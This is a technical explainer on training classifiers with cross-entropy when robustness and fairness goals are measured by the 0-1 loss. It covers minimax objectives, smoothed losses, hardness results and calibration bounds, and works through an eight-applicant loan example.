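# Training on cross-entropy when robustness and fairness are measured by the 0-1 loss

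## Scores, decisions and worst-case objectives

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort loan applicants into those a bank accepts and those it refuses, or photographs of birds by species. Engineers choose a family of models with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training algorithm sets these using examples whose correct class, the label, is already known. For neural networks, the algorithm is nearly always a form of gradient descent. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would change some measure of loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

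People's requirements for a finished classifier mostly concern its decisions. A regulator may want to know whether a bank accepts men and women at similar rates. A security engineer may want to know how often someone could make a correct decision wrong by altering a few pixels. The regulator needs counts of positive decisions, and the engineer needs a count of wrong ones. Gradient descent can't optimize these counts directly, because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves them unchanged. So practitioners train on a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, and rely on the counts to improve along with it.

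Training on cross-entropy works well enough for ordinary accuracy that few people worry about how it differs from the 0-1 loss. Robustness and fairness are more complicated because their training objectives contain a worst case, such as the group with the most errors or the most damaging change to an input, which the training procedure has to find. Searching with cross-entropy can find a different worst case than searching with the 0-1 loss, and so produce a different model.

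### From a score to a decision

A classifier with two classes usually computes one real number for each input, the score, and compares it with a threshold. Write $x$ for the input, $\theta$ for the parameters, $f_\theta(x)$ for the score and $y$ for the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. With the threshold at zero, the decision is

$$\hat y(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f_\theta(x) > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

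Here, a score of exactly zero counts as negative, as in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Credit scoring works the same way, except that the lender picks a cut-off other than zero and accepts everyone above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses American FICO credit scores as its case study. With more than two classes, the model outputs one score per class and the decision is the class with the highest score.

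The 0-1 loss of an example is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right:

$$\ell_{01}(\theta; x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x) \neq y\}.$$

The indicator function $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The loss does not depend on how far the score is from the threshold. If an applicant would have repaid, scores of $-0.1$ and $-10$ both give a loss of 1.

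Cross-entropy does depend on the distance. It starts by turning scores into probabilities. With one score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, the usual formula is

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, $\ell_{CE} = -\ln p_y(x)$. With two classes and a single score this simplifies to

$$\ell_{CE}(\theta; x, y) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y f_\theta(x)}\right).$$

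The cross-entropy loss is about 0.01 when a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The loss grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

When a decision is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has probability at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$ is therefore a smooth upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, list cross-entropy among the differentiable upper bounds on the 0-1 loss, but strictly, this holds only after the rescaling, or equivalently with base-2 logarithms. The rescaling does not change which model minimises the average loss, but it matters when the loss is used to bound the error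 rate.

Averaging a loss $\ell$ over everything the classifier might meet gives the risk. If $P$ is the distribution that produces inputs and labels,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

Nobody can compute this without knowing $P$, so training uses the empirical risk, the average over the $n$ examples at hand:

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

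When $\ell$ is the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong decision and the empirical risk is the share of wrong decisions in the sample. Both are called the error rate. A classifier can have a low error rate and still be useless. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness gives the example of a model that always predicts that a person will not have a fatal traffic accident next year. The model is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk.

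### Eight loan applicants

Suppose a bank has scored eight past applicants, four from group A and four from group B, and knows which would repay. Those who would repay have the label $+1$.

| Applicant | Outcome | Score | Decision | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | repays | 2.0 | accept | 0 | 0.13 |
| A2 | repays | 1.0 | accept | 0 | 0.31 |
| A3 | defaults | 0.5 | accept | 1 | 0.97 |
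| A4 | defaults | −1.0 | refuse | 0 | 0.31 |
| B1 | repays | 1.5 | accept | 0 | 0.20 |
| B2 | repays | −0.5 | refuse | 1 | 0.97 |
| B3 | repays | −0.1 | refuse | 1 | 0.74 |
| B4 | defaults | −2.0 | refuse | 0 | 0.13 |

Three of the eight decisions are wrong, so the error rate is 3/8. The average cross-entropy is 0.47.

Raising B3's score from −0.1 to 0.1 corrects a wrong decision, which lowers the error rate from 3/8 to 2/8 and B3's cross-entropy by 0.100. Raising A1's score from 2 to 4 instead lowers A1's cross-entropy by 0.109 but leaves the error rate unchanged, because A1's decision was already correct. Training on cross-entropy alone would therefore slightly favor the change to A1's score.

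Cross-entropy can still be a reasonable training loss. Over many steps, the gain from raising an already high score shrinks towards zero, and examples near the threshold or on the wrong side of it come to account for most of the loss. But cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss can rank two models differently.

### Rates by group

Group fairness criteria compare rates, and a rate is the average of an indicator function over some set of examples. For a set $D$, the rate of positive decisions is

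$$p^+(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x) > 0\}.$$

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, show that many practical goals can be written as limits on such rates, called rate constraints. Some of these goals are unrelated to fairness. For example, a company that will post a printed catalogue to a tenth of its customers can require a positive rate of 10%, and can check this without labels.

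Demographic parity requires the same positive rate in every group. With $D_A$ and $D_B$ for the two groups of applicants,

$$p^+(D_A) = p^+(D_B).$$

In the table, the bank accepts three of four applicants from group A and one of four from group B, so the gap in acceptance rates is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Lawyers in the United States sometimes use a ratio instead. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the federal employment guidelines, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) cite in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is a third of group A's, which is below that threshold.

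Hardt, Price and Srebro object that demographic parity lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is accepted. They also object that it can rule out a perfect classifier. In the table, two of the four people in group A repay and three of the four in group B do, so a perfect classifier would have positive rates of 1/2 and 3/4, which violates demographic parity.

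Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people whose label is positive. It asks that those who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

$$p^+(D_A[y=+1]) = p^+(D_B[y=+1]),$$

where $D_A[y=+1]$ is the part of group A with label $+1$. This share of true positives that receive a positive decision is the true positive rate. In group A the bank accepts both of the people who repay, and in group B one of three, which leaves a gap of 2/3. A perfect classifier has a gap of zero, whatever the share of repayers in each group. Equal opportunity does place heavy trust in the labels, though. If past records of who repaid are themselves skewed against group B, satisfying it may mean little.

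Worst-group error involves no comparison between groups. It is the highest error rate in any of them:

$$\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x) \neq y\}.$$

Group A has one error in four decisions and group B has two in four, so the worst-group error is 1/2 and the overall error is 3/8. Groups can also consist of images rather than people. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides bird photographs into four groups by whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird and whether the background is water or land. The concern is that a model may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird.

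All of these quantities change in jumps. In a group of four people, changing one decision moves the group's positive rate by 25 percentage points, while changing the scores without flipping any decision leaves the rate unchanged.

### The learner and the adversary

A minimax objective has two players. The learner chooses the parameters $\theta$ to make a quantity $J$ small, and the adversary chooses $a$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of allowed moves to make it large:

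$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\ J(\theta, a).$$

The adversary chooses after seeing $\theta$, so the learner looks for the model whose worst case is least bad. In most of these methods, the adversary is a few lines of code in the training loop that search for the current model's worst case, rather than a hostile person. Both players have the same $J$ in the formula, though in practice they may use different losses. Robustness and fairness problems differ mostly in the set $\mathcal{A}$, and four versions of it matter here. The example for each uses the eight applicants and the 0-1 loss.

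An adversary that weights groups has one non-negative weight $q_g$ per group, and the weights sum to 1. If $R_g(\theta)$ is the risk within group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta).$$

A weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest value. The inner maximum is therefore $\max_g R_g(\theta)$, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, and with the 0-1 loss this is the worst-group error. For the bank, the adversary sets $q_B = 1$ and the maximum is 1/2.

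Groups require somebody to define them. An adversary can do without them by weighting single examples, the set-up that Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) analyse in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{U}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

The weights $r_i$ are non-negative and average 1, and the set $\mathcal{U}$ limits how far they may stray from 1. Without that limit, the adversary would put all the weight on one misclassified person, making the weighted error rate 100%. Hu and colleagues set the limit with an f-divergence, a standard type of measure of the difference between two distributions. A cruder limit that is easier to work with by hand is to cap each weight at 2. The adversary then gives weight 2 to each of the misclassified applicants, A3, B2 and B3, and spreads the remaining 2 over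 the other five, for a weighted error rate of 6/8.

Constraints call for a different kind of weight. Suppose the bank wants a low error rate and also a gap in positive decisions of at most 0.1, a small amount of slack of the sort that *Classification* describes. Let $v_k(\theta)$ be the amount by which the model exceeds the $k$-th limit, negative if there is room to spare. The adversary chooses a multiplier $\lambda_k \geq 0$ for each constraint, in effect a price per unit of violation:

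$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda}\ R(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k v_k(\theta).$$

Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number $B$. The adversary's best reply is then to put all of $B$ on the most violated constraint, or to set every multiplier to zero if the model violates none. Limiting the gap requires two constraints, since either group could be ahead.

With $B = 2$, the bank's present model has a worst-case value of 3/8 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.175, because it exceeds the limit by 0.4. A perfect classifier makes no errors, but its gap of 1/4 in the other direction exceeds the limit by 0.15, so its value is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. A model that accepts B2 and B3 but still wrongly accepts A3 has one error and no gap. Its value is 1/8, so it does better than the perfect classifier under this objective. Whether this result is sensible depends on why the bank wanted parity.

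Agarwal and colleagues let the learner choose a randomised classifier, which is a probability distribution over models. The system draws one model from this distribution for each decision, so the error rate and the positive rates are averages over the models. Randomising can reduce the error that a fairness constraint adds. In a small example in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the best fixed classifier with demographic parity has an error rate of 1/2, while a randomised one achieves 3/8.

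The remaining adversary leaves the weights alone and changes the inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\ \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. For images, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$, which a person would not normally notice. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary picks a separate change for each example, and the change it makes to one doesn't limit the changes it can make to the others.

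In the bank example, suppose small changes to an application form can move any score by up to 1.2 in either direction. A2 drops from 1.0 to −0.2 and loses the loan, and A4 rises from −1.0 to 0.2 and gets one. The other three correct decisions don't change, because their scores are at least 1.5 from the threshold. The error rate rises from 3/8 to 5/8, and the worst group is now A, with three errors in four decisions.

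## Why the 0-1 loss gives no gradient to follow

The 0-1 loss is hard to minimise for three reasons, which people often conflate. It is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. It jumps wherever a score crosses the threshold. And finding its exact minimum can take an infeasible amount of computation, even for a linear classifier. Fixing one of these problems may do little for the others. For example, smoothing the loss removes the jumps, but it leaves much of the flatness and doesn't make the minimum easier to compute in the worst cases.

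### Flat stretches and jumps

We return to the eight loan applicants and assume the bank can change only the cut-off $t$. Each range in the table includes its lower end.

| Cut-off | Applicants accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| below −2.0 | 8 | 3 |
| −2.0 to −1.0 | 7 | 2 |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| −0.5 to −0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| −0.1 to 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
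| 1.5 to 2.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.0 or above | 0 | 5 |

The cut-off is now 0, which gives three wrong decisions. The best cut-offs are between −1.0 and −0.5 and give one. But the error rate is constant from −0.1 to 0.5, so its derivative at 0 is zero and gradient descent leaves the cut-off where it is. The same happens at any other starting point except the eight scores themselves, where the error rate jumps and has no derivative. Frank (2025) states in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the derivative of an indicator function is zero wherever it is defined. This also holds when the adjustable numbers are the millions of parameters in a neural network.

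The jumps in the error rate make it hard to estimate a slope by trial and error. Lowering the cut-off by 0.05 doesn't change the error rate. Lowering it by 0.2 reduces the error rate by 1/8, an apparent slope of 0.625. Raising it by 0.5 also reduces the error rate by 1/8, so the apparent slope has the opposite sign.

Cross-entropy has neither problem. If the bank subtracts $t$ from every score, the derivative of the average cross-entropy at $t = 0$ is about 0.088, so gradient descent lowers the cut-off, which is the right direction. The cut-off settles at about −0.49, where the bank makes two wrong decisions. Lowering it by another 0.01 would take it past B2's score and leave only one wrong decision, but would also raise the average cross-entropy.

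Training on more data would still give a zero gradient. In an infinite population with continuous scores, the error rate is usually a smooth function of the cut-off $t$, and its slope is the density of repayers at $t$ minus the density of defaulters there. But training averages the gradients of individual examples, which are all zero.

### A maximum over groups adds only kinks

Worst-group objectives contain a maximum, which also has points without a derivative, but these are much less troublesome. With the cut-off at 0, the average cross-entropy is 0.43 in group A and 0.51 in group B, so the gradient of the worst-group loss is the gradient of B's loss. Lowering the cut-off reduces B's loss and raises A's until the two meet at about −0.19, below which A is the worse group. The slope of the maximum is −0.16 just below that point and 0.27 just above it, so the curve has a kink there but no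 jump.

At a kink, any weighted average of the slopes on the two sides is a subgradient, which can be used in place of the gradient. Here a weight of about 0.63 on A and 0.37 on B gives a subgradient of zero, which confirms that the kink is the minimum. In practice, an algorithm can use the gradient of whichever group is currently worst and take smaller steps over time. Neural networks already contain similar kinks, in units that output the larger of zero and their input, and gradient descent still works.

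With the 0-1 loss instead of cross-entropy, each group's error rate is a step function of the model's parameters, and so is the maximum of two groups' error rates. Where a step function is flat, its subgradient is zero and gives no direction for updating the parameters. The indicator in the 0-1 loss causes this problem, whether or not a maximum is taken.

### Exact minimisation is hard even for linear classifiers

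An alternative to following gradients is to search directly for the model with the lowest 0-1 loss. For linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces, known algorithms efficiently find a nearly perfect classifier if a perfect one exists. The search can become intractable if every linear classifier gets even a small share of the labels wrong.

According to *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010), finding the linear classifier that agrees with the most examples was already known to be NP-complete. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Amaldi and Kann then showed that getting within a factor of 261/262 of the best agreement is also hard, and later work lowered the factor to just above 1/2. Feldman and colleagues proved that the problem stays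 hard even when a checklist ("accept if all of these conditions hold") classifies the data almost perfectly. For example, if some checklist is right on 99% of the examples, it is still NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on 51%, although always giving the more common answer is right on at least 50%.

These theorems apply only to algorithms that must return a linear classifier, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) also covers algorithms that can return something richer, such as a neural network. It shows that, assuming certain geometric problems used in cryptography are hard, no efficient algorithm can reliably do noticeably better than guessing, even on data where the best linear classifier makes very few errors.

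The problem is much easier when the inputs have a normal distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) studies this case for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Efficient algorithms can then get within a constant factor of the best error rate. The limit on them is much milder than Tiegel's. Under another cryptographic assumption, they can't guarantee an error rate within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best, where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is any positive constant.

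*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) proves a similar hardness result for robust linear classification, where an adversary may change the inputs. All of these results concern worst-case data. A particular bank's data may be easy, and exact solvers can handle some small problems.

### Smoothing the step

The obvious repair is to replace the step with a steep slope. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and choose a temperature $T > 0$. The smoothed loss is

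$$\ell_T(\theta; x, y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-y f_\theta(x)}{T}\right).$$

As $T$ shrinks, this approaches the 0-1 loss at every score except zero. For a correct decision with a score one unit from the threshold, the smoothed loss is 0.27 at temperature 1 and 0.000045 at temperature 0.1. The size of its slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{f}{T}\right)\left(1-\sigma\!\left(\frac{f}{T}\right)\right),$$

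which is the same on both sides of the threshold:

| Distance of score from threshold | Slope at $T=1$ | Slope at $T=0.5$ | Slope at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.495 | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.393 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.210 | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.00000002 |

A closer approximation of the 0-1 loss therefore has a less usable gradient. At temperature 0.1, applicant B3 (score −0.1) accounts for about 94% of the total slope over the eight applicants. The other seven hardly affect the update, even though the model gets two of them wrong.

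The ramp loss is a piecewise-linear alternative. With $m = y f_\theta(x)$, which is positive when the decision is right, Frank gives it as

$$\ell_\rho = \min\left(1, \max\left(1 - \frac{m}{\rho},\, 0\right)\right).$$

The ramp loss slopes only where $m$ is between 0 and $\rho$. With $\rho = 1.8$, its gradient is non-zero for A2, A4 and B1, whose decisions are all correct, and exactly zero for the three applicants whose decisions are wrong. Frank also gives a shifted sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{m-\tau})$ with $\tau > 0$, which is also steepest on the correct side of the threshold.

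Smoothing the threshold into a sigmoid or a ramp doesn't remove the computational hardness either, as *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (2010) proves, again under a cryptographic assumption. But smoothing provably beats cross-entropy in some cases. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) shows that gradient descent on a sigmoid-smoothed 0-1 loss learns linear classifiers despite maliciously chosen label errors, if the inputs have a well-behaved distribution. Under the same kind of noise, a convex loss such as cross-entropy can give an error rate above any fixed multiple of the best one.

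### Recent attempts to train on the 0-1 loss

Several groups tried smoothing again in 2025 and 2026. Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, smooth a whole batch of decisions together. For each class, they divide the batch's scores by a temperature and find the nearest list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to the expected number of examples in that class. The loss is half the squared distance between this list and the true labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a small network's accuracy rose from 88.9% with cross-entropy to 89.2% with this loss in batches of 128, and from 85.4% to 86.5% in batches of 8,192. The gains are modest, and the accuracies themselves are probably a little optimistic because Gomez and colleagues recorded each run's best test accuracy. The loss is also still partly flat, because an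 example whose number reaches exactly 0 or 1 gets no gradient, even if that number is wrong.

A common workaround is to start with an easier loss and gradually sharpen it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) fits a model to people's choices between pairs of AI outputs, making the sigmoid steeper as training proceeds. *Neural Parameter Estimation with Incomplete Data* (2025), on networks that estimate the parameters of statistical models, recommends pretraining with a conventional loss so that the network doesn't get stuck where gradients are tiny.

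*Planning to Learn* (Osband, 2026) provides good evidence that steepness isn't the whole problem. If a classifier draws its decision at random from its own class probabilities, and the correct class has probability $p$, the expected 0-1 loss is $1-p$. This loss is smooth and needs no approximation. With two classes, it is the sigmoid loss at temperature 1. Yet when Osband trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet's photographs, this loss led to an expected accuracy of 4.2%, compared with 62% for cross-entropy. No learning rate that Osband tried raised the 4.2% accuracy to 5%.

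Expected accuracy and cross-entropy weight examples differently. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the correct class, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A gradient step on expected accuracy pushes each example's $z$ upwards with weight $p(1-p)$, while a step on cross-entropy uses weight $1-p$. For examples with $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.01$, the weights are 0.09 and 0.0099 under expected accuracy, but 0.1 and 0.99 under cross-entropy. Training on expected accuracy thus concentrates on examples that are nearly right already. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untrained network gives the correct one a probability of about 0.001, and almost every example starts with a tiny weight under expected accuracy.

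Expected accuracy does better on easier or noisier problems. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught up with cross-entropy after 100,000 steps. When at least 20% of the training labels were wrong, it produced fewer errors than cross-entropy, plausibly because it puts little weight on examples that the network can't fit. Osband proposes a loss that starts close to cross-entropy and moves towards expected accuracy over the course of training. With a constant learning rate, this loss raised ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 67.4% to 69.6%. With a decaying learning rate, the more common choice, the gain was only 0.6 points, and switching from cross-entropy to expected accuracy for the last tenth of training did about as well.

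Sampling has the same difficulty. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a ResNet-50 guess the class of each ImageNet photograph several times, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The standard estimator, REINFORCE, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the guess's log-probability and averages over all the guesses. It needs only the value of the 0-1 loss, not its derivative, and on average gives the gradient of expected accuracy. Training with REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with a very large number of guesses. Averaging over only the correct guesses worked much better. If $p$ is the probability of a correct guess and $N$ is the number of guesses, this on average multiplies the gradient of $p$ by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$. That factor approaches cross-entropy's $1/p$ as $N$ grows, so the method that worked approximates training on cross-entropy.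 At $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100$, the factor is about 95, compared with 1 for REINFORCE and 1,000 for cross-entropy.

### Evaluating a loss and differentiating it

The learner needs a gradient with respect to the model's parameters, but many adversaries don't. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, make this point about the multipliers on constraints. Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda)$ for the constrained objective, $R(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k v_k(\theta)$, where $v_k$ is again the violation of the $k$-th limit. Its derivatives for the two players are

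$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \lambda_k} = v_k(\theta), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla R(\theta) + \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla v_k(\theta).$$

The adversary's derivative is the violation, which the bank can find by counting decisions. The bank's acceptance gap exceeds the limit by 0.4, so a step size of 0.5 raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.2. The learner's derivative contains $\nabla v_k$, which is zero almost everywhere when $v_k$ is made of counts. Raising the multiplier therefore doesn't change the learner's update until a smooth function replaces $v_k$ for the learner.

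Group weights work the same way. The derivative of $\sum_g q_g R_g(\theta)$ with respect to $q_g$ is $R_g(\theta)$, so the bank's adversary needs only the two error rates, 1/4 and 1/2, to move weight towards group B. Weights on single examples require only each example's loss, which is 0 or 1, so all of these adversaries can keep the 0-1 loss.

A learner could also use only evaluations of the loss, changing the parameters at random and keeping the changes that lower it. Evolution strategies do something similar, but *A projection-based framework for gradient-free and parallel learning* (2025) points out that they can require too many evaluations to be practical for large networks.

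Evaluation is also practical for the adversary only if it has few alternatives to compare or a quick way to find the worst one. Two groups are easy to check, but Huang and Juba consider an auditor who must search every subgroup that a plane through the origin can separate from the rest, for the one whose rate of positive decisions differs most from the overall rate. Under their cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a subgroup whose violation is even a modest fraction of the largest.

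An adversary that changes inputs faces a similarly large search. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and even if the adversary could only raise or lower each one by a fixed amount, it would have $2^{3072}$ combinations to try. Attacks on neural networks therefore usually follow a gradient with respect to the input. The gradient of the 0-1 loss is zero both before and after the decision flips, so these attacks need a differentiable loss, as the learner does. The adversary can use a different loss from the learner's, such as the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, while the learner trains on cross-entropy.

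## Choosing a loss for the learner and a loss for the adversary

Without an adversary, training on cross-entropy is supported by a theorem that a model close enough to the lowest possible cross-entropy is also close to the lowest possible error rate. With an adversary, we have to choose a loss for both the learner and the adversary, and much less of the theorem holds for the combined objective.

### How cross-entropy limits the error rate

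Suppose 60% of the applicants with a certain credit history repay, and the bank can't tell which ones will. Accepting them all gives an error rate of 40%, the lowest possible, and refusing them all gives 60%. The average cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.673, when the model gives repayment a probability of 0.6. A model with a score of exactly 0 gives repayment a probability of 0.5 and refuses everyone, with a cross-entropy of 0.693. Its cross-entropy is only 0.020 above the minimum, but its error rate is 20 percentage points above the minimum.

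Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved a bound on how far a classifier's expected 0-1 loss can be above its minimum, given how far its expected training loss is above its own minimum. The theorem covers any non-negative training loss $\phi(m)$ that depends only on $m = y f(x)$. Let $\eta$ be the probability that an input's label is $+1$, and let $H(\eta)$ be the infimum of the expected loss $\eta\,\phi(f) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-f)$ over all scores $f$. The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, the infimum over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly greater than $H(\eta)$. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. Cross-entropy is calibrated because it is convex and its derivative at zero is $-1/2$.

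For a convex calibrated loss, the calibration bound is

$$\psi\big(R_{01}(f) - R_{01}^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*, \qquad \psi(s) = \phi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+s}{2}\right).$$

The starred risks are the lowest that any function can achieve, and the classifier that achieves $R_{01}^*$ is the Bayes classifier. The proof goes input by input. A decision that differs from the Bayes classifier's adds $s = |2\eta - 1|$ to the error rate at that input and at least $\psi(s)$ to the surrogate risk there. Since $\psi$ is convex, averaging over inputs preserves the inequality. The applicants above are a worst case, with $\eta = 0.6$ and $s = 0.2$.

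For cross-entropy in nats (that is, with natural logarithms), $\psi(s) = \frac{1+s}{2}\ln(1+s) + \frac{1-s}{2}\ln(1-s)$, which is at least $s^2/2$. Therefore

$$R_{01}(f) - R_{01}^* \le \sqrt{2\,\big(R_{CE}(f) - R_{CE}^*\big)}.$$

An excess cross-entropy of 0.02 permits up to 20 points of excess error. Guaranteeing at most one point of excess error requires an excess cross-entropy below 0.00005. Engineers usually can't check this, because a training log records the cross-entropy, not its excess over $R_{CE}^*$, which depends on the unknown label probabilities.

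### Losses with a linear bound

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, $\max(1-m, 0)$. Bartlett and colleagues calculate $\psi(s) = s$ for it, so if the excess hinge loss is 0.02, the excess error is at most 2 percentage points. The table shows the penalty under each loss for wrongly refusing the applicants with a 60% chance of repaying.

| Loss | Value at score 0 | Lowest value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
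| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| Exponential, $e^{-m}$ | 1 | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Squared hinge, $\max(1-m,0)^2$ | 1 | 0.960 | 0.040 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The three losses with a small excess are curved at zero, while the hinge loss is straight there. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proved that convex losses with positive curvature at zero always have a square-root bound. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructed convex, smooth losses with a linear bound, a combination many researchers had thought impossible, but these losses need a special rule for turning scores into decisions. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) achieved the same with the ordinary rule. Its loss is a straight line for scores between −1 and 1, with smooth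 curves joined at both ends, so it has no curvature at zero. This loss improved on cross-entropy by 2.6% on CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels.

A loss can have a linear bound and still be hard to train on. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) derives such a bound for $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct class, but in Osband's ImageNet experiment a model trained on this loss barely learned. The bound also has a factor equal to the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes an excess loss of 0.001 is compatible with any error rate.

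Cross-entropy has a linear bound when the labels are not too noisy. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, assumes that $\eta$ is always at least $\beta$ away from 1/2 and shows that the excess error is then at most $2\beta/\psi(2\beta)$ times the excess cross-entropy. If every applicant's chance of repaying is at least 90% or at most 10%, the factor is about 2.2. For an excess cross-entropy of 0.02, the excess error is then at most about 4 percentage points instead of 20. This may partly explain why cross-entropy works so well on clean image data.

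### When the model class is restricted

The starred risks assume that the learner can choose any function. A bank that has to use a simple scorecard can't, and the scorecard with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the lowest error rate.

In the earlier example of the eight applicants, the cut-off with the lowest cross-entropy leads to two wrong decisions, while the best cut-off leads to only one. Compared with the best model in its class, the chosen model has no excess cross-entropy but an excess error of 1/8. Mao and colleagues (2024) cite work by Long and Servedio, who found much worse cases, where minimising a consistent loss leaves a constant error rate while minimising an inconsistent one brings the error rate close to zero.

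Researchers therefore defined a version of consistency for a given model class $\mathcal{H}$. As Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, state it, a loss is $\mathcal{H}$-consistent if every sequence of models in $\mathcal{H}$ whose surrogate risk approaches the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$ also has a 0-1 risk that approaches the lowest in $\mathcal{H}$. This applies only in the limit. In 2022, Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds, which also apply to a model that is merely close to the minimum:

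$$R_{01}(f) - R_{01}^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_{01}(\mathcal{H}) \le \Gamma\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + M_\phi(\mathcal{H})\big).$$

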